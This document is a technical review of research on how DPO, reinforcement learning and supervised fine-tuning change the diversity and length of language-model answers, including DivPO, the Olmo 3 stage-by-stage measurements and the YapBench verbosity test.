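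In tests on mathematics problems, extra variety lowered accuracy when only one answer counted but helped on hard problems when the model could try many times. The team trained the same SFT model on UltraFeedback with DPO and with SPL, then gave each resulting model up to 128 attempts at each problem. DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On hard ones, the SPL models did worse on the first attempt but overtook DPO with more attempts. On the hardest school mathematics problems, SPL's accuracy after 128 attempts was 10% higher than DPO's, and SPL needed only 84 attempts to match DPO's 128-attempt result.

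### Choosing rare good answers

Developers often build DPO pairs by sampling several answers, scoring them with a reward model, and pairing the best with the worst. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changed how those pairs are chosen but kept the DPO loss, with beta at 0.1.

Their method, DivPO, forms one group of high-scoring answers and one of low-scoring answers. It uses the rarest answer in the high group as the chosen one and the most common answer in the low group as the rejected one. A threshold, $\rho$, sets the size of the groups. If scores for a prompt run from 0 to 10 and $\rho$ is 30%, the high group contains answers scoring 7 or more and the low group those scoring 3 or less. With $\rho$ at zero, the method is ordinary DPO. DivPO can measure rarity by the probability the model assigns to an answer, by how uncommon the answer's words are,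 or by another language model's rating of how unusual it is.

In one test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation, in a strict data format called JSON. Before any further training, it named more than 10% of these people Astrid. The team sampled 10,000 answers from each model and divided the number of different names, cities and occupations by the number of valid answers. Every valid answer had the same reward, so ordinary DPO trained on valid answers against invalid ones. The last column is calculated from the reported percentages:

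| Model | Average share of distinct entries | Valid answers | Approximate number of distinct first names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 24.1% | 45.5% | 1,390 |
| SFT | 17.4% | 99.6% | 2,210 |
| DPO | 20.4% | 99.3% | 2,280 |
| DivPO (word frequency) | 45.0% | 98.7% | 4,900 |
| Online SFT | 17.1% | 99.5% | 2,480 |
| Online DPO | 8.5% | 99.99% | 1,160 |
| Online DivPO (word frequency) | 54.1% | 99.8% | 5,190 |

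The online versions sample new answers from the model as it trains, while the others use a fixed set. The 45.6% increase in diversity that the abstract reports for DivPO is in percentage points, from 8.5% for online DPO to 54.1% for online DivPO, which makes the output more than six times as diverse. A reward model gave the two models' answers about equal scores for quality.

The drop from 24.1% to 20.4% after ordinary DPO isn't clear evidence of lost variety. The DPO model gave more than twice as many valid answers as the starting model, and the share of distinct names falls as a sample grows because names start to repeat. An unchanged distribution of names could produce both figures. The theory predicts no change in that distribution, since answers with equal rewards should keep their relative probabilities.

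Online DPO produced fewer distinct names than the starting model, even though it gave twice as many valid answers. The valid answers still had equal rewards, so the formula for the optimal policy can't explain this loss of variety. Lanchantin and colleagues point to a feedback loop in which a model with less varied answers also trains on less varied data. Reinforcement learning similarly settled on one of two equally rewarded numbers in an experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues. But online SFT had a loop like this too and was about as varied as ordinary SFT, so training on its own samples isn't enough to make a model lose variety.

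In a second test, the model listed five words that could appear in a story with a given title. The reward model's scores differed between answers in this test, and DPO trained on the highest-scoring answer against the lowest-scoring one. DivPO with $\rho$ at 30% used 13.6% more distinct words than the starting model and 74.6% more than DPO. These figures imply that DPO used about 35% fewer distinct words than the starting model. DivPO's quality, as measured by the reward model, was 6.4% lower than DPO's.

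For one of the titles, "The Eyes of the World", DPO used 31 different words across 16 lists and repeated "witness" 11 times. DivPO used 58 different words and had the same average quality score.

The gains were smaller in full stories. The number of distinct words was 766 for the starting model, 708 for DPO and 814 for DivPO with $\rho$ at 30%. DivPO's count was 15% higher than DPO's, but its quality score was slightly lower. At a $\rho$ of 50%, the count rose to 921 and quality fell further. The trained models supplied only the five words for each story, and the original Llama model turned them into a paragraph. The experiment shows that varied prompts produce more varied stories, but it provides little evidence about the prose of a model trained with DPO.

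SFT on the highest-scoring lists reduced the number of distinct words in the stories to 704, about as far as DPO did. Training on a narrow set of good answers can therefore reduce variety even when the loss doesn't push down rejected answers.

DivPO shows that the DPO loss doesn't have to make answers uniform, since the same loss and beta can produce more variety when the pairs favour it. It doesn't show that the usual pairs are biased against variety, because choosing improbable answers adds a preference for rarity, roughly the reverse of typicality bias, that could offset a loss of variety from any cause.

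The same strategy works with reinforcement learning. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* adds a reward for novelty to PPO. This increased diversity over ordinary PPO by an average of 18% for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 14% for a 3-billion-parameter one.

Ko and colleagues kept the pairs fixed and changed how the loss treats two good answers. Their models had to complete tasks such as navigating a simple world or buying a product online, where several routes could succeed. Ordinary DPO trains a model only to prefer successful routes to failed ones, and sets no target for dividing probability among the successful ones. Their loss sets that target by flattening the reference model's proportions. If the reference model takes two successful routes 80% and 20% of the time, the default target is 67% and 33%. With the same data for every method, this loss gave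 the highest success rate and the widest range of successful routes, ahead of DPO and adapted versions of DivPO. In these tasks, at least, some of the missing variety came from DPO's lack of a target for dividing probability among successful routes.

### Changing the divergence

Slocum and colleagues adjusted the weight on one part of the KL penalty, but other researchers have replaced the penalty itself. Lanchantin and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Wang and others ran DPO with several divergences. The usual reverse KL gave the highest accuracy and the least diversity, while forward KL gave the most diversity but lower accuracy.

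The two divergences treat abandoned answers very differently. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often and the policy almost stops giving one of them:

| Policy's split between the answers | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 90% / 10% | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 99.99% / 0.01% | 0.69 | 3.91 |

The reverse KL cannot exceed 0.69 in this example, so a large enough reward can always justify dropping the second answer. The forward KL grows without limit as the answer disappears, which protects variety. But it protects bad answers as well as good ones, which probably explains the loss of accuracy.

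The derivation of DPO still works with the forward KL. Solving for the reward gives an implicit reward of

$$\hat r(x,y) = -\beta\, \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels, as $\beta \log Z(x)$ did. For the pair in the earlier training example, which had a margin of 0.5 under ordinary DPO, the forward version gives a margin of about 2. The policy can therefore match a given preference without making the rejected answer as rare.

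This comparison tests the penalty more directly than adding an entropy bonus does, because both versions pull the policy towards the same reference model and neither rewards variety for its own sake. The result agrees with the earlier calculation for a 60/40 preference, where the forward KL kept more of the less popular answer than the reverse KL did, though still very little when beta was small.

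### Models that are too varied

Each of these experiments treats more variety as an improvement, at least until quality suffers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* instead compares the variety in models' answers with the variety in people's and finds that some models vary too much.

It measures the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match, which it calls the collision probability:

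$$C(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)^2$$

In the imagined survey on reducing inequality, where opinion split 55%, 20%, 15% and 10%, two random people would agree about 37.5% of the time. Two answers from a model that always recommended a higher minimum wage would agree every time. Dividing the model's agreement rate by the human rate gives a ratio of 2.7. The model is too uniform if the ratio is above 1 and too varied, or *over-dispersed*, if it is below 1.

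The experiments used four small chat models from the Gemma and Qwen families. The models answered questions from three large opinion surveys as members of particular demographic groups. At the start, three of the four gave answers that were too uniform, with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, while Qwen3.5-2B was closest to the human level. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on real people's answers. With more than about 3,000 examples, the typical ratio was within 10% of the human level for every model on every survey.

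Fine-tuning on less data could make results worse. Early in training, Qwen3.5-2B's ratio on one survey rose to 2.2 before coming back down.

The results were different for programming, where the researchers compared the structure of the models' programs with that of human solutions to the same problems. Both Gemma models were too uniform, but both Qwen models were too varied, and the most varied had a ratio of 0.74. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four ratios towards 1. Some of the excess variety may have been mistakes, because the human programs had all passed the problem's tests, while the models' programs only had to be valid Python.

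The paper also proves that a model close enough to the human distribution must have about the right diversity. If $p$ is the distribution of human answers and $q$ is the model's, then

$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)}$$

If the divergence is 0.01, for example, the two collision probabilities can differ by at most 0.1.

These results show that fine-tuning does not always make models more uniform, but they concern SFT. SFT trains a model to match the distribution of answers in the data, so more data brings the model closer to human variety. DPO has a different target, and in the survey example with beta at 0.1, more comparisons would bring the model closer to recommending the minimum wage almost every time rather than 55% of the time. According to the paper, such effects of the objective persist as preference data grows.

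Another series of controlled runs suggests that how diversity is measured matters as much as the stage of training. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes the variety of a model's next-token predictions from the variety of its finished answers, and reports that supervised and reward-based fine-tuning affect the two differently.

### What readers would notice

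None of the diversity scores above measures blandness, and they are imperfect measures of diversity too. Kirk and colleagues chose theirs partly because Tevet and Berant (2021) had found that those scores agree well with human judgments of diversity. Karouzos and colleagues cite the same work to say that automatic measures fall short of human judgments. Both can be true because a measure can correlate with people's judgments without matching them.

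A high score for quality doesn't rule out generic prose either. Kirk and colleagues used GPT-4 as a judge, Slocum and colleagues used GPT-4o mini and a reward model, and Lanchantin and colleagues used a reward model. Earlier tests found that reward models often favour vague writing when people don't.

Slocum and colleagues generated 100 very short stories about a doctor and a close relative, which is the closest these experiments come to the reader's complaint. The DPO model often reused the same name for the doctor and the same family relationship. In both printed examples, Dr. Amelia cares for her elderly or ailing father. A reader who asked for several stories would soon notice the repetition. But the comparison doesn't include Mistral-7B-Instruct before DPO, so the repetition may have been present before DPO training.

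The SPL stories show how variety can increase without making the writing less bland. Dr. Alanna has a mother with cancer and Dr. Emma Hughes has an unconscious sister, so the names and relatives have changed, but all four stories are still about a doctor with a sick or frail relative. The style is similar too, with a "heavy heart" and a "heart swelling with love" from DPO and a heart that trembles from SPL. One of the SPL stories also becomes harder to follow when an unexplained character called Brenden appears. Four examples can't establish a pattern, but counting distinct names would show a clear improvement where a reader might see very little.

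Outside experiments, Kobak and others (2024), cited by Slocum and colleagues, found that words typical of ChatGPT became far more common in academic papers after its release. This is evidence of a recognisable style across many subjects, but it doesn't show the cause, because ChatGPT's training included both SFT and PPO. Kirk and colleagues tested for the same kind of sameness under controlled conditions by comparing outputs across prompts, and found a small effect for PPO.

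Hedging and uniform tone are harder to assess from this work because none of the main measures counts hedges or rates tone. A model could begin every answer with the same cautious sentence and still score well if the rest of the text varied.

Karouzos and colleagues cite Peeperkorn and others (2025), who found that diversity in creative writing dropped most steeply at the DPO stage. They also cite Shypula and others (2025), who found that preference-tuned models are more varied than their alternatives when only high-quality outputs count. The two results are compatible if much of the variety that training removes comes from poor answers. Because both concern diversity, they don't establish whether a single story reads as generic.

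Human ratings can rise as diversity falls. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites an experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024) in which help from generative AI improved the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more alike. The experiment tested people writing with AI assistance, not DPO, so it can't settle whether DPO makes prose bland.

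## DPO compared with reinforcement learning in matched runs and released models

To test fairly whether reinforcement learning causes long or bland answers, researchers would train one copy of an SFT model with DPO and another with PPO on the same preferences, then compare the length and variety of their answers. The original DPO experiments come close to matching the training in this way, but they mainly report quality. Studies of released models have measured variety and verbosity more carefully, but those models differ in much more than their training algorithm.

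### DPO against PPO in the original experiments

In the film review experiment, a classifier supplied the true reward, so Rafailov and colleagues could measure how much reward each method achieved at a given KL divergence from the reference model. They did 22 training runs across the methods and tested the models every 100 steps. DPO got more reward than PPO at the same divergence, even when PPO trained on the classifier's own scores instead of a learned reward model.

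Both methods have the same optimal policy in theory, so the gap suggests that PPO fell short of it. A flawed reward model can't be the reason, because PPO did no better with the true reward. Two models trained on the same preferences could therefore differ in length or variety because one got closer to the optimum.

For the Reddit summaries, DPO and PPO started from the same SFT version of GPT-J, an open language model. GPT-4 compared their summaries with human-written ones and preferred DPO's about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%. Both figures are for a temperature of zero, at which the model always picks the most likely next token. Rafailov and colleagues tuned PPO's settings but did little to tune DPO's beta, so DPO might have done better with more tuning.

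They also asked people to compare summaries directly. Each row of this table shows how often a model's summaries beat those of PPO at temperature zero:

| Summaries from | People | GPT-4, simple question | GPT-4, also asked about concision |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, temperature 0.25 | 58% | 47% | 54% |
| SFT model, temperature 0.25 | 43% | 27% | 32% |
| PPO, temperature 1 | 17% | 13% | 12% |

The DPO comparison had 272 human responses. If they were independent, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, so people probably preferred DPO's summaries, but perhaps only slightly. The people judging agreed with one another on just 65% of these comparisons.

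GPT-4 chose PPO's summaries slightly more often than DPO's when asked only which better captured the important points of the post, but it chose DPO's more often when also asked which was more concise. Rafailov and colleagues added the question about conciseness because GPT-4 otherwise picked longer, more repetitive summaries than people preferred, and they used that version for their main results.

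DPO and the SFT model scored 7 and 5 points higher against PPO when the question to GPT-4 mentioned concision than when it didn't, so PPO's summaries may have been longer or more repetitive. However, differences this small could be noise, and the paper's main results don't include the length of the summaries.

DPO's summaries also lost less quality at higher temperatures, while PPO's could become as poor as those of the original GPT-J. Rafailov and colleagues count this as an advantage, but it could also be a sign that DPO's summaries were less varied. At a temperature of 1, a model samples from its own probabilities without sharpening them. If the most likely token has a probability of 99% at each step, a 38-token summary will match the temperature-zero version about 68% of the time, compared with about 2% if the probability is 90%. A model with little variety would therefore lose little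 quality as the temperature rises. Sampling several summaries of each post would have tested this explanation, but the main results include no measure of diversity.

The same models also summarised news articles, which they had not seen in preference training. At temperature zero, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones 36% of the time, while PPO's did so 26% of the time. DPO's lead was wider on this unfamiliar text, although PPO had trained on extra Reddit posts without human labels.

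Rafailov and colleagues did not run a matched comparison of DPO and PPO on dialogue. They tried a public PPO model trained on the Helpful and Harmless data, but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the base Pythia 2.8B. As a stand-in for PPO, they took 128 replies from a fine-tuned model and kept the one a reward model scored highest. DPO did about as well as this method or better.

Best-of-128 sampling may be an adequate substitute for PPO when measuring quality, but it is a poor guide to how PPO affects length or variety. Picking the best of 128 replies can't produce a KL divergence above about 3.9, and it doesn't train the model, so it can't teach it a habit. Length may also partly explain DPO's success on dialogue, because Park and colleagues later found that DPO roughly doubled the length of replies on the same data, and GPT-4 was the judge in both studies.

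Separate studies suggest that PPO can lengthen answers about as much as DPO. In one run by Singhal and colleagues, PPO more than doubled the average length. But the models, labels and KL penalties differed from those in the DPO study, so the comparison can't show which method lengthens answers more.

### DPO as one stage of three

Some developers now use DPO alongside reinforcement learning rather than in place of it. Meta used both for Llama 3. The research institute Ai2 trains Olmo 3 with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from a finished Olmo 3 model's answers alone whether DPO or reinforcement learning made them similar.

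Ai2 also released the models from the intermediate training stages, so Karouzos and colleagues could measure how varied the answers were after each stage. They tested 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter model on 15 tasks, including summaries, programming, mathematics, stories and contested questions, using 500 prompts for most tasks.

Twelve of the versions come from three lines of training, all starting from the same base model:

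- **Think** models write out their reasoning before answering. Their SFT data consists of about 2.3 million examples written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO then uses about 200,000 preference pairs.
- **Instruct** models answer directly. Training starts from the Think model after SFT and adds a second round of SFT on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. DPO uses about 260,000 pairs.
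- **RL-Zero** models skip SFT and DPO and go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

The preference data also differs from the human comparisons in the original DPO experiments. Many pairs come from delta learning, and the Instruct line adds pairs that a GPT model judged.

### How much variety each stage removed

Karouzos and colleagues express each change in semantic diversity as a percentage of the base model's. A loss of 10 points therefore means the same amount at every stage. This table shows the average and six of the tasks:

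| Task | Think: SFT | Think: DPO | Think: RL | Instruct: SFT | Instruct: DPO | Instruct: RL | RL-Zero: share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 tasks | −62 | −4 | +4 | −38 | −23 | −5 | 93% |
| Stories | −56 | −6 | −1 | −49 | −9 | −4 | 100% |
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | −70 | −8 | +11 | −20 | −53 | −1 | 71% |
| Contested questions (PRISM) | −75 | −3 | +1 | −65 | −11 | −1 | 95% |
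| Everyday instructions (Alpaca) | −56 | −7 | +9 | −47 | −15 | −2 | 76% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | −64 | −6 | 0 | −39 | +21 | −37 | 95% |
| Predicting what code does (CRUXEval) | −60 | −8 | +6 | −9 | −63 | −3 | 103% |

SFT reduced variety the most on average in both lines. DPO's effect differed widely between tasks. In the Instruct line, it lowered variety by 63 points on one task and raised it by 21 on another.

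The average for Instruct SFT can be misleading because that stage didn't start from the base model. The first round of SFT had already cut diversity to 38% of the base model's level, and the second round, on broader data, raised it to 62%. DPO then reversed nearly all of that gain, reducing diversity to 39%.

The finished Think and Instruct models kept 38% and 34% of the base model's diversity, though they lost it at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data affects when diversity falls and how sharply, but not the level at which it settles. They compared only two model lines, which share a first stage, so this is weak evidence that models in general settle at a similar level.

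Sampling settings explain little of the loss. The team sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, although the developers recommend 1.0 for the base model. Switching from the recommended settings to the shared ones lowered the base model's semantic diversity by only 11% on average.

### Why DPO's effect differed between the lines

Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO did little to the Think model because SFT had left it little variety to lose. That is only part of the explanation, because DPO removed about a tenth of the diversity remaining after SFT in the Think model but more than a third in the Instruct model.

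They also argue that a model with little variety produces small DPO gradients, because the chosen and rejected answers are both close to what it would normally write. But in the DPO loss, every pair starts with the same weight, however varied the policy's answers are. In delta learning, other models write the answers, so a lack of variety in the policy doesn't make the two answers in a pair more alike.

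The preference data is another possible cause. The Think and Instruct lines share a pool of DPO prompts, but the Instruct pairs include multi-turn conversations and judgments from a GPT model. If those judgments consistently favour one style, they could narrow the model's answers more than the Think pairs do. Training each line's SFT model on the other line's pairs would separate the effect of the starting model from that of the data.

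Each stage of each line also has only one model, so it isn't clear how much the figures would change if Ai2 repeated the training.

### When lower variety came with better answers

The largest losses of diversity under DPO sometimes came with large gains in quality. In the Instruct line, DPO cut the semantic diversity of CNN/DailyMail summaries from 0.22 to 0.08, while the share of summaries that GPT-4.1 mini chose over the human-written ones rose from 20% to 95%. The SFT model was evidently bad at this task, so much of the variety that DPO removed may have come from bad summaries.

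Reddit summaries didn't follow that pattern. DPO cut their diversity by about a quarter, from 0.27 to 0.20, while their win rate with the judge fell from 72% to 70%.

On contested questions, the models had lost most of their variety before DPO began. Karouzos and colleagues also checked whether answers to the same question contradicted each other, using a score that is above 1 when contradictions outweigh agreement. The base model scored 1.09 and the Instruct model scored 0.93 after SFT, then 0.97 after DPO. The answers had therefore moved towards agreement during SFT, although the theory predicts that DPO will amplify majority opinions. Contradictions don't always reflect healthy disagreement, since a confused model can also contradict itself.

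School mathematics is the clearest example of reinforcement learning reducing variety more than DPO. In the Instruct line, DPO raised semantic diversity from 0.105 to 0.141 and reinforcement learning cut it to 0.078. The reward checked whether the final answer was correct, which probably favoured the solution method that worked most often. Accuracy rose from 77% to 80%.

Similar answers also make repeated attempts less useful. When the base model attempted each GSM8K problem 16 times and gave its most common answer, its accuracy rose by 24 percentage points. The finished Think model gained 0.4 points, partly because it was already right 93% of the time and had little room to improve.

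### Stories

Peeperkorn and others (2025) found that diversity in story writing fell most steeply at the DPO stage. But in Olmo 3, SFT reduced story diversity far more than DPO did, by 56 points compared with 6 in the Think line and by 49 compared with 9 in the Instruct line.

Both findings can be true of the models concerned. If SFT on broad data leaves a model with varied stories, DPO has more variety to remove, as happened with news summaries in the Instruct line. The choice of diversity measure may matter too. The studies do not support a general rule that DPO is the main cause of similar stories.

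DPO still had a noticeable effect on the stories in Olmo 3. It removed 15% of the semantic diversity left after SFT in the Think line and 18% in the Instruct line. It also made the wording more varied:

| Model | Variety of meaning | Variety of wording | Win rate over the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.54 | 0.23 | – |
| Think, after SFT | 0.24 | 0.73 | 96.8% |
| Think, after DPO | 0.21 | 0.83 | 98.0% |
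| Think, finished | 0.20 | 0.80 | 97.3% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 0.28 | 0.72 | 93.1% |
| Instruct, after DPO | 0.23 | 0.80 | 96.9% |
| Instruct, finished | 0.20 | 0.79 | 97.3% |

The base model's low score for wording may come from repetition within its stories, since base models often get stuck repeating themselves. If so, the large rise after SFT would partly reflect more fluent writing.

The high win rates are also less impressive than they look, because a fluent but generic story can easily beat an incoherent one from the base model.

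### Reinforcement learning without SFT or DPO

The six RL-Zero models kept an average of 93% of the base model's semantic diversity. This is only weak evidence that reinforcement learning preserves diversity, because on many tasks these models had barely changed. Their accuracy on GSM8K ranged from 50% to 61%, against 56% for the base model. Their stories were about as varied as the base model's and no better, winning around half of the comparisons. Their rewards weren't designed to improve stories.

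The average also hides large losses on everyday instructions, where three of the six models lost about half of the base model's semantic diversity. One of them, trained with general rewards, kept 49%, and the judge preferred its answers to the base model's 77% of the time. So reinforcement learning can make a model's answers less diverse even without SFT or DPO.

That result is inconsistent, though. One model trained on programming rewards kept 56% of the diversity on these instructions, while another trained longer on those rewards kept 98%. The Vendi score also fell much less than the average distance between answers did. For the model with general rewards, the score fell from 2.2 to 2.0.

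Reinforcement learning can also improve a model greatly without reducing the overall variety of its answers. The longer programming run raised first-attempt accuracy on HumanEval, a programming test, from 1.6% to 66.5%, while semantic diversity across all answers rose slightly, from 0.41 to 0.44. The trained model's correct programs were more alike than the base model's, with a diversity of 0.07 against 0.12, but the base model produced few correct programs to compare.

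None of this directly tests RLHF. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning relies on *verifiable rewards*, which often come from a program that checks whether an answer is correct. A check on the final answer to a mathematics problem gives no credit for style, unlike a reward model fitted to human preferences. The Think and Instruct lines also use no KL penalty during reinforcement learning. The results show that reinforcement learning doesn't always reduce variety, but they can't show how PPO would have changed these models if trained on the same preference pairs as DPO.

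### Can sampling bring the variety back?

Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether the Think models gave similar answers because they reasoned first. They made the models skip the reasoning by starting each answer with an empty reasoning section. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 18 points, and the team reports that diversity didn't recover on any task.

Their own figures for summaries contradict that. Without reasoning, the finished Think model's semantic diversity rose from 0.16 to 0.32 on Reddit posts and from 0.09 to 0.22 on CNN/DailyMail articles. The summaries also got much worse, with win rates falling from 38% to 13% on Reddit and from 98% to 50% on CNN/DailyMail. Much of the added variety probably came from bad summaries, so the result still doesn't offer a useful way to make answers more varied.

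The team also says that changes at the sampling stage alone can't fix the loss of diversity. That conclusion is too broad to draw from removing the reasoning, especially as Zhang and colleagues got more varied creative writing from other finished models just by changing the prompt.

### Answer length across the Olmo 3 stages

Karouzos and colleagues report answer lengths only as averages across all 13 models, such as 704 words for stories and 120 for CNN/DailyMail summaries. Readers can't tell from these averages whether answers grew longer at the DPO stage.

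On everyday instructions, DPO raised the Instruct model's win rate over the base model from 49% to 74%, and reinforcement learning then lowered it to 66%. The Think model's win rate rose from 84% to 95%, then fell back to 84%. DPO may have improved the answers, or it may have made them longer in a way that GPT-4.1 mini rated higher. The win rates can't distinguish between these explanations without the missing answer lengths for each stage.

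### Verbosity in deployed chat models

YapBench, a test by Borisov and colleagues, measures excess length in finished chat models from many companies, counting the characters beyond a minimal answer. The researchers used no system prompt and, where possible, a temperature of zero. The overall score averages a model's median excess in three categories: near-empty messages, factual questions and one-line coding requests.

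Scores ranged from 23 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 1,427 for GLM-4.5. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4 scored 51 and GPT-4 Turbo scored 253. Olmo 3.1 32B Think, a larger relative of the models in the diversity study, scored 531.

A model could be brief in one category and wordy in another. GPT-5 typically added fewer than 9 characters to a factual answer but 273 to its reply to a near-empty message. Gemini 3 Flash's reply to a message containing only the number 42 included *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, the atomic number of molybdenum, the angle of a rainbow and the baseball player Jackie Robinson.

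These results can't isolate the effect of DPO because Borisov and colleagues don't group the models by training method, and companies often don't publish enough detail for others to do so. The models also differ in size, training data and intended use.

Even a setting that users can change may have a large effect. Some models appear twice among the 76 entries, with reasoning on and off, and the score counts only the final answer. Turning reasoning on raised Qwen Plus's score from 267 to 800 but lowered DeepSeek V3.2's from 426 to 215. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 97 without reasoning and 99 with it.

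The trend towards wordier models is also too weak to blame on a change in training methods. Among the 57 models with available release dates, release date accounts for only about 4% of the variation in verbosity. If there were no trend, a sample of this size would still show a correlation at least this strong more than one time in ten.

Borisov and colleagues cite the original DPO paper and the Tulu 2 report as evidence that DPO lengthens answers. The DPO paper's main results don't include answer lengths. The Tulu 2 evidence is stronger, because Lu and colleagues later measured a clear increase in length in their own runs.

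A more direct test could be to run the YapBench prompts on the Olmo 3 models before DPO, after DPO, and after reinforcement learning, and measure how much unnecessary text each stage adds.
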